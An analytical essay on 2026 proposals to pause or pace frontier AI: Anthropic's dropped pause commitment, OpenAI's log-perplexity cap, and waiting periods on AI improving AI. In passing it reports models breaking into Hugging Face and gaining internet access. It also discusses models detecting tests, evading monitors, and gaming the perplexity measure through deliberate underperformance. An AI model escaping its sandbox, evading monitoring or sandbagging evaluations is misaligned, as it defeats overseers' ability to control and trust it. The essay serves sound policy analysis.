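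Anthropic's explicit commitments to delay cover only "highly capable" models, which its policy defines as ones that cross the threshold for automated research. A model could cross both biology thresholds without being covered. Even if that model could replace the rare experts in novel weapons, and users could easily get round its filters, the policy would promise strong protections but not explicitly commit Anthropic to delay.

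Even for a highly capable model, Anthropic promises to delay development and release in only two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then make a strong argument that the risk is contained before going ahead, but this duty ends if it loses its lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It must then match their precautions before going ahead.

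If a careless competitor is close behind, neither promise applies. Anthropic could then argue that its model adds little to the danger others already create. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, would have to approve a decision that relied heavily on this argument. The company also says it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the promises do not cover.

### How the promise to stop changed

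Anthropic's original promise was much simpler. Its policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, and made no exception for what competitors were doing.

Anthropic kept this commitment through 2025 but loosened some of the rules around it. In March 2025 it stopped promising to define the tests for the next level of danger before building models at the current level. In May it narrowed its security standard, which no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders, arguing that the biological danger at that level came from many people bypassing the filters. That reasoning is plausible for biological danger, but the change made the standard easier to meet.

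Anthropic dropped the commitment in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. It argued that if one developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member preferred more flexible responses rather than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In April the company added the sentence about considering a pause in other cases.

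The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. Some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments are worth anything.

Anthropic is repeating the displacement argument, which is a good argument against a halt by a single company. But competition was already fierce when Anthropic made its promise in 2023, and a promise to stop is most useful when a company has strong reasons to continue. Anthropic also wrote in the new policy that the situation it feared, in which it stopped while others carried on without strong protections, had "not yet arisen". The change therefore weakens the case for relying on voluntary thresholds more than the case for thresholds in general. A law could impose the original rule on every developer in a country at once, so competitors there would gain nothing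 from a rival's caution.

### What companies stopped in 2026

Companies did stop some things that year, mostly outside the procedure just described.

In April Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. The restriction limited who could use one model and did not halt training. By November the company had a newer model in the series, Claude Mythos 5.2.

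OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would pause some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks, Axios reported. Its models had broken into Hugging Face the month before. The pause covered one training method and had a fixed length, so it could end without anyone showing that a danger had passed.

OpenAI's next halt was broader. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and testing its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company said it now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the barriers. A central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

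The fourth stop is still in force. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive said the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the pause is meant to keep safety and security measures in step with development. It will last until the company's filters against misuse improve. Anthropic also delayed training its next model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay.

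Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Holding back a release is consistent with that view, because the company can keep building and studying models it does not sell. This approach is close to the late pause that Bostrom favours, and both depend on keeping the unreleased model secure.

These cases show that a company can stop without a binding promise. Anthropic restricted its releases after dropping its commitment to pause training, and OpenAI halted its most important work for 11 days while racing its competitors. The cases are weaker evidence that companies will stop for long. Both of OpenAI's pauses lasted two weeks or less, and Anthropic's hold has only just begun. Anthropic also decides for itself when its filters are good enough, so its customers and competitors cannot tell how soon the hold will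 end.

The September halt was a response to something a model had already done, whereas the 2023 proposal uses a test to warn of danger beforehand. Stopping after an incident is reasonable when the damage is small, but it would be a poor plan for the catastrophes the frameworks are meant to prevent.

### Dangers on the list and off it

A rule tied to a specific ability fits the harm better than a rule about generality. If the worry is biological weapons, a developer can filter questions about dangerous pathogens and leave the model available to programmers and translators. The developer needs to halt only if the filter fails, and can resume once it works. By contrast, the 2023 open letter called for systems that were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" in every respect.

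Such a rule also holds up better than a compute ceiling as methods improve, because a model that reaches the same ability with a tenth of the compute still crosses the threshold.

The rule can also apply before anyone has proved the harm. Anthropic already treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the threshold for known weapons, according to the model's system card of September 2026, although the Hong trial found no significant benefit to novices from the models of mid-2025. A company gives up little by adding a filter while the harm is uncertain, but it would give up much more by withdrawing the whole model.

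The weakness of these rules is that they cover only the dangers someone has listed. Anthropic's table has no separate threshold for hacking, the ability that led the company to restrict Mythos Preview. Anthropic was free to restrict the model anyway, but no rule required it to. A regulator using the same list would have had no basis for requiring the restriction.

A longer list of dangers would help with hacking, now a well-known danger, but not with the unforeseen abilities that Aguirre expects general models to have.

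Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI partly fills this gap. It depends on whether people rely heavily on a system with wide access and some capacity for deception, not on a subject such as biology. However, Anthropic's plan at this threshold is mainly to describe the risk in its reports. Its wider recommendation calls for a strong argument that the systems will not carry out sabotage, which is much harder to satisfy than a demand for better filters. The policy acknowledges that the models might detect or manipulate the tests.

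Withholding a model from release also does not prevent harm from its use inside the company. It keeps the model from customers who might misuse it, but the automated-research threshold concerns what the developer does with its own models. A company could refuse to sell a system because of its hacking ability and still use it to build the next one.

### When a threshold is hard to see

The thresholds themselves are harder to apply than a count of operations. Anthropic counts the pace of AI progress as doubled if a year brings as much progress as two years would have brought without much help from AI. In its example, developers normally use three times as much compute each year and get three times as much out of it, a combined gain of 9. Double the pace would be

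*9² = 81 times in one year.*

The company must also find it plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, and think the trend is likely to accelerate further. It changed this threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July version, very fast progress could continue indefinitely without meeting this threshold, even with AI doing most of the research, as long as overall progress stayed steady.

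Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated that the company's own figures implied 1.97, according to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. With the example's numbers, that would be a yearly gain of

*9^1.97 ≈ 76 times instead of 81.*

Nothing important changes between 76 and 81, and the measurements are far too rough to tell them apart. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it "plausible" that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold, but agrees with Anthropic that their catastrophic risks were low. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

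In October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it told them it had met the threshold, judging by its rate of progress and what it expected from future models. According to the document describing Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, that model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

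Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about where the research is going. Using forecasts is sensible, because by the time a trend shows up in test results, the research behind it is finished. But outsiders cannot check the forecasts, some of which Anthropic has kept secret. Crossing the line also did not bring an automatic halt, and the company said it was still "evaluating the implications". Its promise to delay when it has a clear lead probably does not apply either, since Lotz quotes Amodei describing American frontier companies as rarely more than a few months apart.

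Biology raises the same difficulty, and its threshold isn't numerical. In November Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's threshold for novel weapons. This meant deciding whether the model could replace one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists for a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities. Nobody can safely test this directly, so testers have to infer the answer from smaller tasks. A model may do well on most of these and still fail at the critical step, or do poorly on most and succeed at it.

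Mowshowitz agreed with the company's judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that tests of this kind would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. The doubt is reasonable, because if skill in biology jumped as skill in hacking did on the UK institute's hardest network, an accurate finding that Mythos 5.2 was below the line would be weak evidence about its successor. Anthropic's own *Risk Report* (2026) lists a similar limitation in its case on misalignment, where the relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

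The interval between risk reports makes this worse, because they can be six months apart and, at the recent pace, time horizons more than triple in that time. Anthropic promises an additional analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those already assessed, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway research. The second promise still allows a month of internal use after the company has recognised the greater risk.

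A wide margin is the obvious protection against a jump in capabilities, and both sides of the 2023 exchange accepted this. Anthropic's early policy set a sixfold buffer between the models it had tested and the level of concern. In 2024 the company replaced the buffer with informal estimates of future progress, because it said the science of testing was too immature to show how large a buffer should be. But that uncertainty is at least as good a reason to keep a generous buffer as it is to drop a fixed one.

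## OpenAI's proposed limit on a single measure of general ability

Each of Anthropic's thresholds covers a listed danger. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limiting general ability itself, whatever it turns out to include. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), he wants AI companies to agree on a score that none of their models will pass until people can monitor such models better. The score is log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen.

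Amodei had urged companies in September to slow down together, but KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) points out that this left open how to measure their speed.

### How log-perplexity works

In pretraining, the first stage of its training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. To test it, researchers take an unfamiliar text and look up the probability that the model gave to each token that really came next. They take the natural logarithm of each probability, reverse the sign and average the results:

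*log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ... + ln pₙ) ÷ n*

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains this with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that each word is one token and that, after "I", a model gives "really" a probability of 25%, then "like" 50%, then "chocolate" 12.5%. Its log-perplexity on these three tokens is

*(1.39 + 0.69 + 2.08) ÷ 3 ≈ 1.39.*

Perplexity is *e* raised to the log-perplexity. Here it is 4, which means that on average the model was as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely words. If a better model gave "chocolate" a probability of 50%, the log-perplexity would fall to 0.92. Because lower is better, a limit on ability would be a minimum score.

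OpenAI uses code from its own codebase as the test text. Overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports Pachocki's figures. The table lists them and converts each into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gives to the correct token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
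| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | About 0.76 | 47% |
| Window where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | About 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% |

The typical probability rose by only ten percentage points between GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and a model that could do new mathematics. Small differences in the score can therefore matter a great deal, so companies would have to measure it precisely.

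### Why limit prediction?

Pachocki argues that most modern AI techniques, though they seem to target separate abilities, harness what a model has already learned by predicting text. Predicting text is mathematically equivalent to compressing it, because a program that can guess most of what comes next can store the text in less space. So he holds that "the main way new surprising capabilities emerge is by progress on compression", and that a prediction score could serve as a shared benchmark of general intelligence. This benchmark would work the same way however much of the research AI did.

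He extrapolates from recent progress and expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. He does not know what they will be, and says that companies may not be testing for them. He also expects that the main ways of checking a model's behaviour will become less reliable, and that models will recognise more often that they are being tested.

His first limit would hold until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached "a certain concrete milestone". His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The proposal is therefore a conditional halt, with a more specific condition than a general demand for safety. He also wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models, and how to look for holes in each one's safety case, by the time anyone uses them.

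Unlike the company frameworks, a limit on prediction could apply to an ability that nobody had thought of. Some older evidence also links prediction to general ability. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared how well language models compress text with how well they do on tests, and found a roughly linear relationship. But the paper was published before companies began training models on a large scale to reason through problems, so it can't show that the relationship still held afterwards.

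A link between prediction and general ability also doesn't show which abilities will appear at which score. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted where on OpenAI's chart any of them would fall. The window is therefore a guess that something important will happen at about 0.70, and the score doesn't estimate how dangerous it will be. A limit there would be a precaution taken because nobody knows what will happen, like the low ceiling in the draft treaty, but OpenAI's limit would let companies continue until they were close to the window.

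### Limits relative to people

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They still call it imperative to build smarter AI, but want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit.

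OpenAI favors perplexity as the measure, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ", and says that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. It argues that companies must share the same rules so that careful ones do not fall behind, and cites the cost of its own pause in September. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

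In a short commentary on *People must remain in control of the future*, Stephen Downes (2026) dismisses all this as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a fair description of the essay, since it would not require any company to do anything differently. It is less fair to Pachocki, who at least names a range of scores and a kind of milestone.

The essay's limit is "relative to people", which adds a difficulty that Pachocki's version did not have. Log-perplexity compares one model with another, and there is no score at which a model becomes as capable as a person, let alone twice as capable. Altman and Brockman leave it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but society could not express that decision as a log-perplexity without a second measure connecting the score to human ability.

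### Seven times faster since February

Pachocki published scores for 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. To estimate the speedup mentioned earlier, Cotra and Denain fitted the scores with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Log-perplexity falls by about 0.022 a year along the first line and about 0.156 a year along the second. They left OpenAI's newest internal model out of the fit.

The difference is important for anyone planning a limit. To get from 0.76 to 0.70, the upper edge of Pachocki's window, OpenAI would need

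*0.06 ÷ 0.022 ≈ 2.7 years*

at the old rate, but only

*0.06 ÷ 0.156 ≈ 0.38 years,*

or under five months, at the new one. Suppose that a binding limit took 12 months to arrange, as in the earlier example of a halt. At the new rate the score would fall by 0.156 in the meantime, so governments that wanted to stop at 0.70 should have started when the best model was at about 0.86. OpenAI has already gone below 0.8. A promise among a few companies could be quicker than a law, but it would have to come within months.

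The new rate is uncertain because it is based on a few models released within a year. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR estimates a speedup of four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend. If the old rate was 0.022 a year, a fall of 0.06 would take only three to eight months.

A more mundane explanation for the break, which gw (2026) argues for in *gw's Shortform*, is that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If that is right, the steep fall is partly catching up and should slow down when the backlog is gone. gw does not claim to be certain, but Anthropic's figures give the idea some support. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less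 clearly, and that it had kept falling in earlier years while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

According to gw, OpenAI also tested overhang by accident. Its log-perplexity scores, which fall as models improve, hardly moved for two years while its researchers kept finding better methods, and then fell quickly. A cap on log-perplexity that did not restrict research could lead to a similar jump in ability. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to a post about the proposal, raised this as an objection to any limit on the models a company may train. He would rather cap computing power or delay deployment.

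Other critics distrust the test itself. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, because newer models train on more code and OpenAI tests them on code. OpenAI admits its test set is small. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) doubts that the acceleration is an artefact but allows that it could be. A study of open models, described below, got similar results from code, web pages and other text, which weakens Ord's worry about code.

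### Ability that the score does not show

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan published Anthropic's curve in return for OpenAI's. But he thinks loss has three drawbacks as a limit. The most important is that it does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems, write code and behave as assistants.

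Kaplan compares loss with a capability index, which combines many tests into one number, to show what loss misses. The best-known index, Epoch AI's, draws on 37 benchmarks, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The table gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models on an index abbreviated AECI, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
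|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same log-perplexity, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on the index. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

If the companies had agreed in 2023, soon after GPT-4, not to go below 0.90, then by these figures the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o1 and o3, which were more capable. Mowshowitz similarly points out that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later training and from models that reason at length before answering.

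Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning does not improve the score. He would defend the measure by saying that later training only draws out what the predictor has learned. But someone worried about a cyberattack has the same reason to worry whether the skill came from a better predictor or from better use of an old one.

The two kinds of measure also show progress speeding up at different times. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a single jump in scores and then a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models, but OpenAI's log-perplexity barely moved in that period. In 2026 log-perplexity began to fall quickly, but the indices show no matching break, according to Techkoll. Somebody watching only one of these measures would have missed one of the two accelerations.

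METR's researchers suggested a reason on 5 December, in a note they describe as less thoroughly reviewed than their reports. Models may differ in how well they use extra tokens when working on an answer. Getting better at this would raise test scores without changing the predictor, and the balance between the two kinds of progress may have shifted over time. If the explanation is right, a limit on log-perplexity would slow only one of these kinds of progress.

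### Slowing progress by half

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much a limit would slow progress. He used 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 whose weights anyone can download. He measured how well the base model behind each one predicted recent text that none of them could have trained on, expressed as log-perplexity. He then fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's index from its log-perplexity and release date.

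At the same log-perplexity, a model released a year later scored about 6.9 points higher. The best open models as a group gained about 13.3 points a year. The ratio is

*6.9 ÷ 13.3 ≈ 52%,*

with a plausible range from 35% to 75%. Ivanov concludes that a cap on log-perplexity could at most halve the speed of AI progress, if the result carries over to the leading companies' private models, which he says is far from certain. Ability that would have taken two years to reach would then take a little under four.

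The real slowdown would probably be smaller, since companies that could no longer gain from better pretraining would move their money and researchers to reinforcement learning. Kaplan counts this shift as another drawback and, oaoage reports, thinks it could make development more dangerous. One reason to agree is that reinforcement learning rewards a model for results, so the model may learn to get them in ways its trainers did not intend.

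A limit that only halved the pace could still be useful, as in the earlier example where safety work nearly kept up with rising risk. But the limit in that example slowed everything down, whereas a cap on log-perplexity would slow only pretraining. The methods Kaplan considers riskier would continue at full speed or faster.

Improvements in pretraining weaken the proposed limit less than they weaken a compute ceiling, and the same is true of the companies' capability thresholds. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, considered perplexity a much better measure than compute alone because AI seems to speed up AI research largely by getting more capability from each computing operation.

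Regulators have been wrong before about which source of progress to watch. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that new laws assumed more advanced AI would come from larger pretraining runs, when companies were already turning to reasoning because pretraining might be stalling. OpenAI's figures for 2026 show that pretraining either had not stalled or had since recovered. A 2025 law that ignored pretraining, or ignored everything else, would have needed rewriting a year later.

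### Doing badly on purpose

Under OpenAI's proposal, a company near the limit would want its model to score worse, which is easier to arrange than a better score. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite however capable it is, because it gives zero probability to a letter that sometimes appears.

A less obvious version of the trick would also work. Suppose that the test text has 10,000 tokens and that a developer trains its model to give 50 of them, all instances of some harmless symbol, a probability of one in a billion. Each adds 20.7 to the total, so the average rises by about

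*50 × 20.7 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 0.10.*

A model that had reached 0.66 would appear to be at 0.76, which would hide nearly eight months of progress at the new rate. An auditor who looked at the individual tokens would notice this version at once, but a developer could spread the damage over many tokens. Kaplan's remaining drawback is that a company can move the figure without crude sabotage, since the figure depends on the training mix and the test format.

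David Manheim, who argued for an international review body in 2023, thinks that log-perplexity is harder to manipulate than most plausible measures, though a developer could easily sabotage it on a known text. That seems right. To prevent this, an independent body could keep the test text secret, change it often, and run the test itself on the model as it was before later training. OpenAI's current test is unsuitable because it uses the company's own private code. Other companies also measure loss on their own code, so until they share a test, only the slopes of their curves are comparable.

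A shared text would still leave the problem of tokens. Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Shorter pieces are easier to guess, so the average per token comes out lower. Suppose that two models predict a passage of 600 characters equally well, with a total of 117 before averaging:

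| | Tokens in the passage | Log-perplexity per token | Total per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with longer tokens | 130 | 0.90 | 0.195 |
| Model with shorter tokens | 180 | 0.65 | 0.195 |

Under a limit of 0.70 per token, development of the second model would have to stop and development of the first could continue, even though both predict the passage equally well. Dividing by characters instead of tokens removes the difference. People from OpenAI quickly replied to Manheim that the adjustment was easy and that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal. Manheim accepts that Pachocki's wording allows an adjustment, but objects that a company seeking a common rule in good faith would not leave its competitors to explain why the rule must change to be fair.

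Two inspectors could agree on a model's score if they used a secret text, a standard unit and a fixed format. They could not do this with the 2023 letter's threshold, "more powerful than GPT-4". But the score would measure how well the model predicts text, and the figures for GPT-4o and o1 show that this is only part of what people mean by general ability.

### One number or several

According to oaoage, Kaplan wants to track a model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, rather than rely on a single measure, and he says Anthropic will share data with OpenAI and others. An index of overall ability would have put o3 well above GPT-4o. A test of evading monitors is closer than log-perplexity to Pachocki's own condition for passing the first limit. The measure of research speed reflects Kaplan's main concern, recursive self-improvement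 without human oversight.

More measures give a better picture of a model, but they make a rule harder to write. If companies had to stop when any one measure passed its threshold, an error in the least reliable measure could halt development. If every measure had to pass, a company could continue by keeping one score low. An index averages over tests, so it could miss a sudden success at one dangerous task, as the average did for the UK institute's hardest network. A model that is good at evading monitors may also be good at hiding that ability.

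OpenAI's proposal may involve several measures, since Pachocki wrote of limits "based on perplexity and other measurements", though he did not say what the others were. Kaplan's criticism is decisive against log-perplexity as the only limit, but weaker against using it as one of several.

How well a general measure tracks the risk depends on which harm people fear. A limit on log-perplexity works best if the danger is an unforeseen ability that emerges from better prediction. It would do little about a hacking skill that came from later training, or about a specialised model. Evo 2, which was trained on DNA, would presumably predict OpenAI's code very badly, so the limit would never apply to it, however good it became at biology. Supporters of specialised AI might welcome this, but someone worried about engineered viruses would need a separate rule.

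The end of the halt is harder to define than its beginning. A successor to chain-of-thought monitoring might work on today's models but fail on the first model beyond the limit, which nobody would yet have been allowed to train. Stein-Perlman doubts that anybody knows, or will soon know, how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. Manheim, who agrees that a limit only on pretraining is not enough, would stop all training until there are agreed rules. Without such rules, each company would decide for itself when the milestone had been reached, and by then it would have a strong commercial reason to decide that it had.

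## Anthropic's proposed speed limit on AI that improves AI

Anthropic proposes limiting how quickly companies move from one level of AI ability to the next, mainly by making them wait before using a new model to help build its successor. Training and research would continue, so the limit would slow AI development without pausing it. OpenAI's proposal would instead hold AI at a chosen level of ability.

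The general idea already had support inside the industry. In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement now signed by 1,386 people, including Amodei and Kaplan of Anthropic, Pachocki of OpenAI and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind. They warned that companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI abilities might then grow too fast for anyone to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and political ways to control the pace of automated AI development.

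The signatories asked for tools to slow down later, not for anyone to slow down now. Both people who wanted to stop at once and people who expected never to need the tools could sign. In a personal comment, John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he would like companies to start designing the tools before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, thought pacing would work only internationally and that a bad version could make things worse.

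### Amodei's case for slowing down

Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for an actual slowdown for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face. He thought a more capable group of AI agents with the same faults could have done catastrophic damage.

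Amodei still thinks the pause the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023 made little sense, because nobody had a good use for the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He thinks a slowdown could greatly reduce the risk if it added a year or two before models reached critical abilities and researchers spent that time on alignment.

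This is close to Nora Belrose's argument that researchers need capable models to study, except that Amodei thinks such models now exist. He probably undervalues the models of 2023, since several alignment researchers said at the time that GPT-4 gave them plenty to do. His argument is also hard to turn into a rule about timing, because stronger models will always be more informative, and in 2028 somebody could dismiss the models of 2026 in the same way. Amodei can answer that today's models already misbehave in the ways researchers most need to understand, which is a better reason to slow down now than any comparison with earlier models.

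Amodei rejects a full halt, a position he repeated in his second essay, in November. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not.

The first two reasons also apply to a slowdown. Two years at half speed give up as much progress as a one-year halt followed by a year at full speed, and they use up as much of a country's lead. A slowdown has some advantages over a halt that delays progress equally. Researchers get new models to study along the way, and there is no single restart when developers can use all the chips and methods they have saved up. But a halt is easier to check, because inspectors only have to establish whether a forbidden activity is going on, while enforcing half speed would require them to know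 what full speed would have been.

### The terms

Amodei's September plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, roughly the same access as its own employees. He compares this to regulators sometimes placing supervisors inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

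In November Amodei proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes his view that governments should be able to block a model's training, internal use, or release if the model poses an unacceptable risk. He therefore accepts halting a particular model, though he rejects halting the whole field.

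The proposals with a length attached are these:

| Measure | Status | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before using a new frontier model in research to improve later models | Anthropic's voluntary experiment | 14 days after training |
| The same kind of wait for every frontier company | Proposed law | 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend |
| Delay in pretraining Anthropic's next model | Under way | At least six weeks, from November to January |

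### The loop and the wait

In recursive self-improvement, a company uses its best model to write code, run experiments and suggest better training methods. This work leads to a better model, which the company then uses for the same work. If each cycle takes less time than the last, progress accelerates even if the company hires nobody and buys no more chips.

Amodei points out that using AI to improve AI is a matter of degree. For years, AI companies have used models for routine jobs such as writing the code that filters training data. At the other extreme, each model would build its successor with no human intervention or understanding. He thinks it would be dangerous for any company to go that far, and he proposes the waiting period as a way to set a limit before that point.

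An example with invented numbers shows how a wait slows progress. Suppose a company needs 120 days to build model 2 with the help of model 1, and each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the last one did. Without a wait, model 3 takes 120 ÷ 1.5 = 80 days. With a 60-day wait, researchers do half the work at the old speed in the first 60 days, then switch to model 2 and finish the other half in 60 ÷ 1.5 = 40 days, for a total of 100 days.

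| | Finished without a wait | Finished with a 60-day wait | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 2 | Day 120 | Day 120 | None |
| Model 3 | Day 200 | Day 220 | 20 days |
| Model 4 | Day 253 | Day 293 | 40 days |
| Model 5 | Day 289 | Day 347 | 58 days |

Three waits of 60 days delay model 5 by only 58 days, because research continues with the older models. If the company stopped all research during each wait, the delay would be 180 days.

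The wait does more to prevent a runaway. Without it, each interval is a third shorter than the last, and the intervals add up to

*120 ÷ (1 − 2/3) = 360 days,*

so the company would finish an unlimited number of models within a year. In reality the supply of chips and the time that experiments take would stop this long before then. But with the wait it could not happen even on paper, because in any 60 days researchers can use only models that existed when those days began. This gives some support to Amodei's comparison of the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Progress still accelerates in the example, though less sharply.

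The rule restricts only the use of a general model to improve AI. During the wait, a company could still sell the model or use it to study safety. But using it to improve AI produces another general model, which is likely to be better at biology, hacking and law as well as at research. Delaying that use therefore slows the growth of every ability, including those nobody has thought to list. A ban on social scoring, by contrast, removes one practice and does not affect other uses of AI. The wait would not apply to a specialised program that was good at AI research and little else, unless the law covered such programs separately.

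### How much AI speeds up the research

How much a wait matters depends on how much AI is contributing. The best available evidence on this is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time researchers at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

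The headline estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before comes largely from the company's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities, which would make the recent improvement look too large, or its models are less tuned to the tests than its competitors'.

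In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) report for the Associated Press that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. METR also found no bottleneck, such as a data shortage, holding Anthropic back. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it soon might.

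These figures give a rough maximum for how much a wait can slow Anthropic. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, as METR tentatively estimates, the pace without AI's help would be about 1.2. Removing that help entirely would slow Anthropic by roughly 40%. A wait removes only the newest model's advantage over the one before it, so at present it should slow the company much less. The maximum will rise if AI takes over more of the research.

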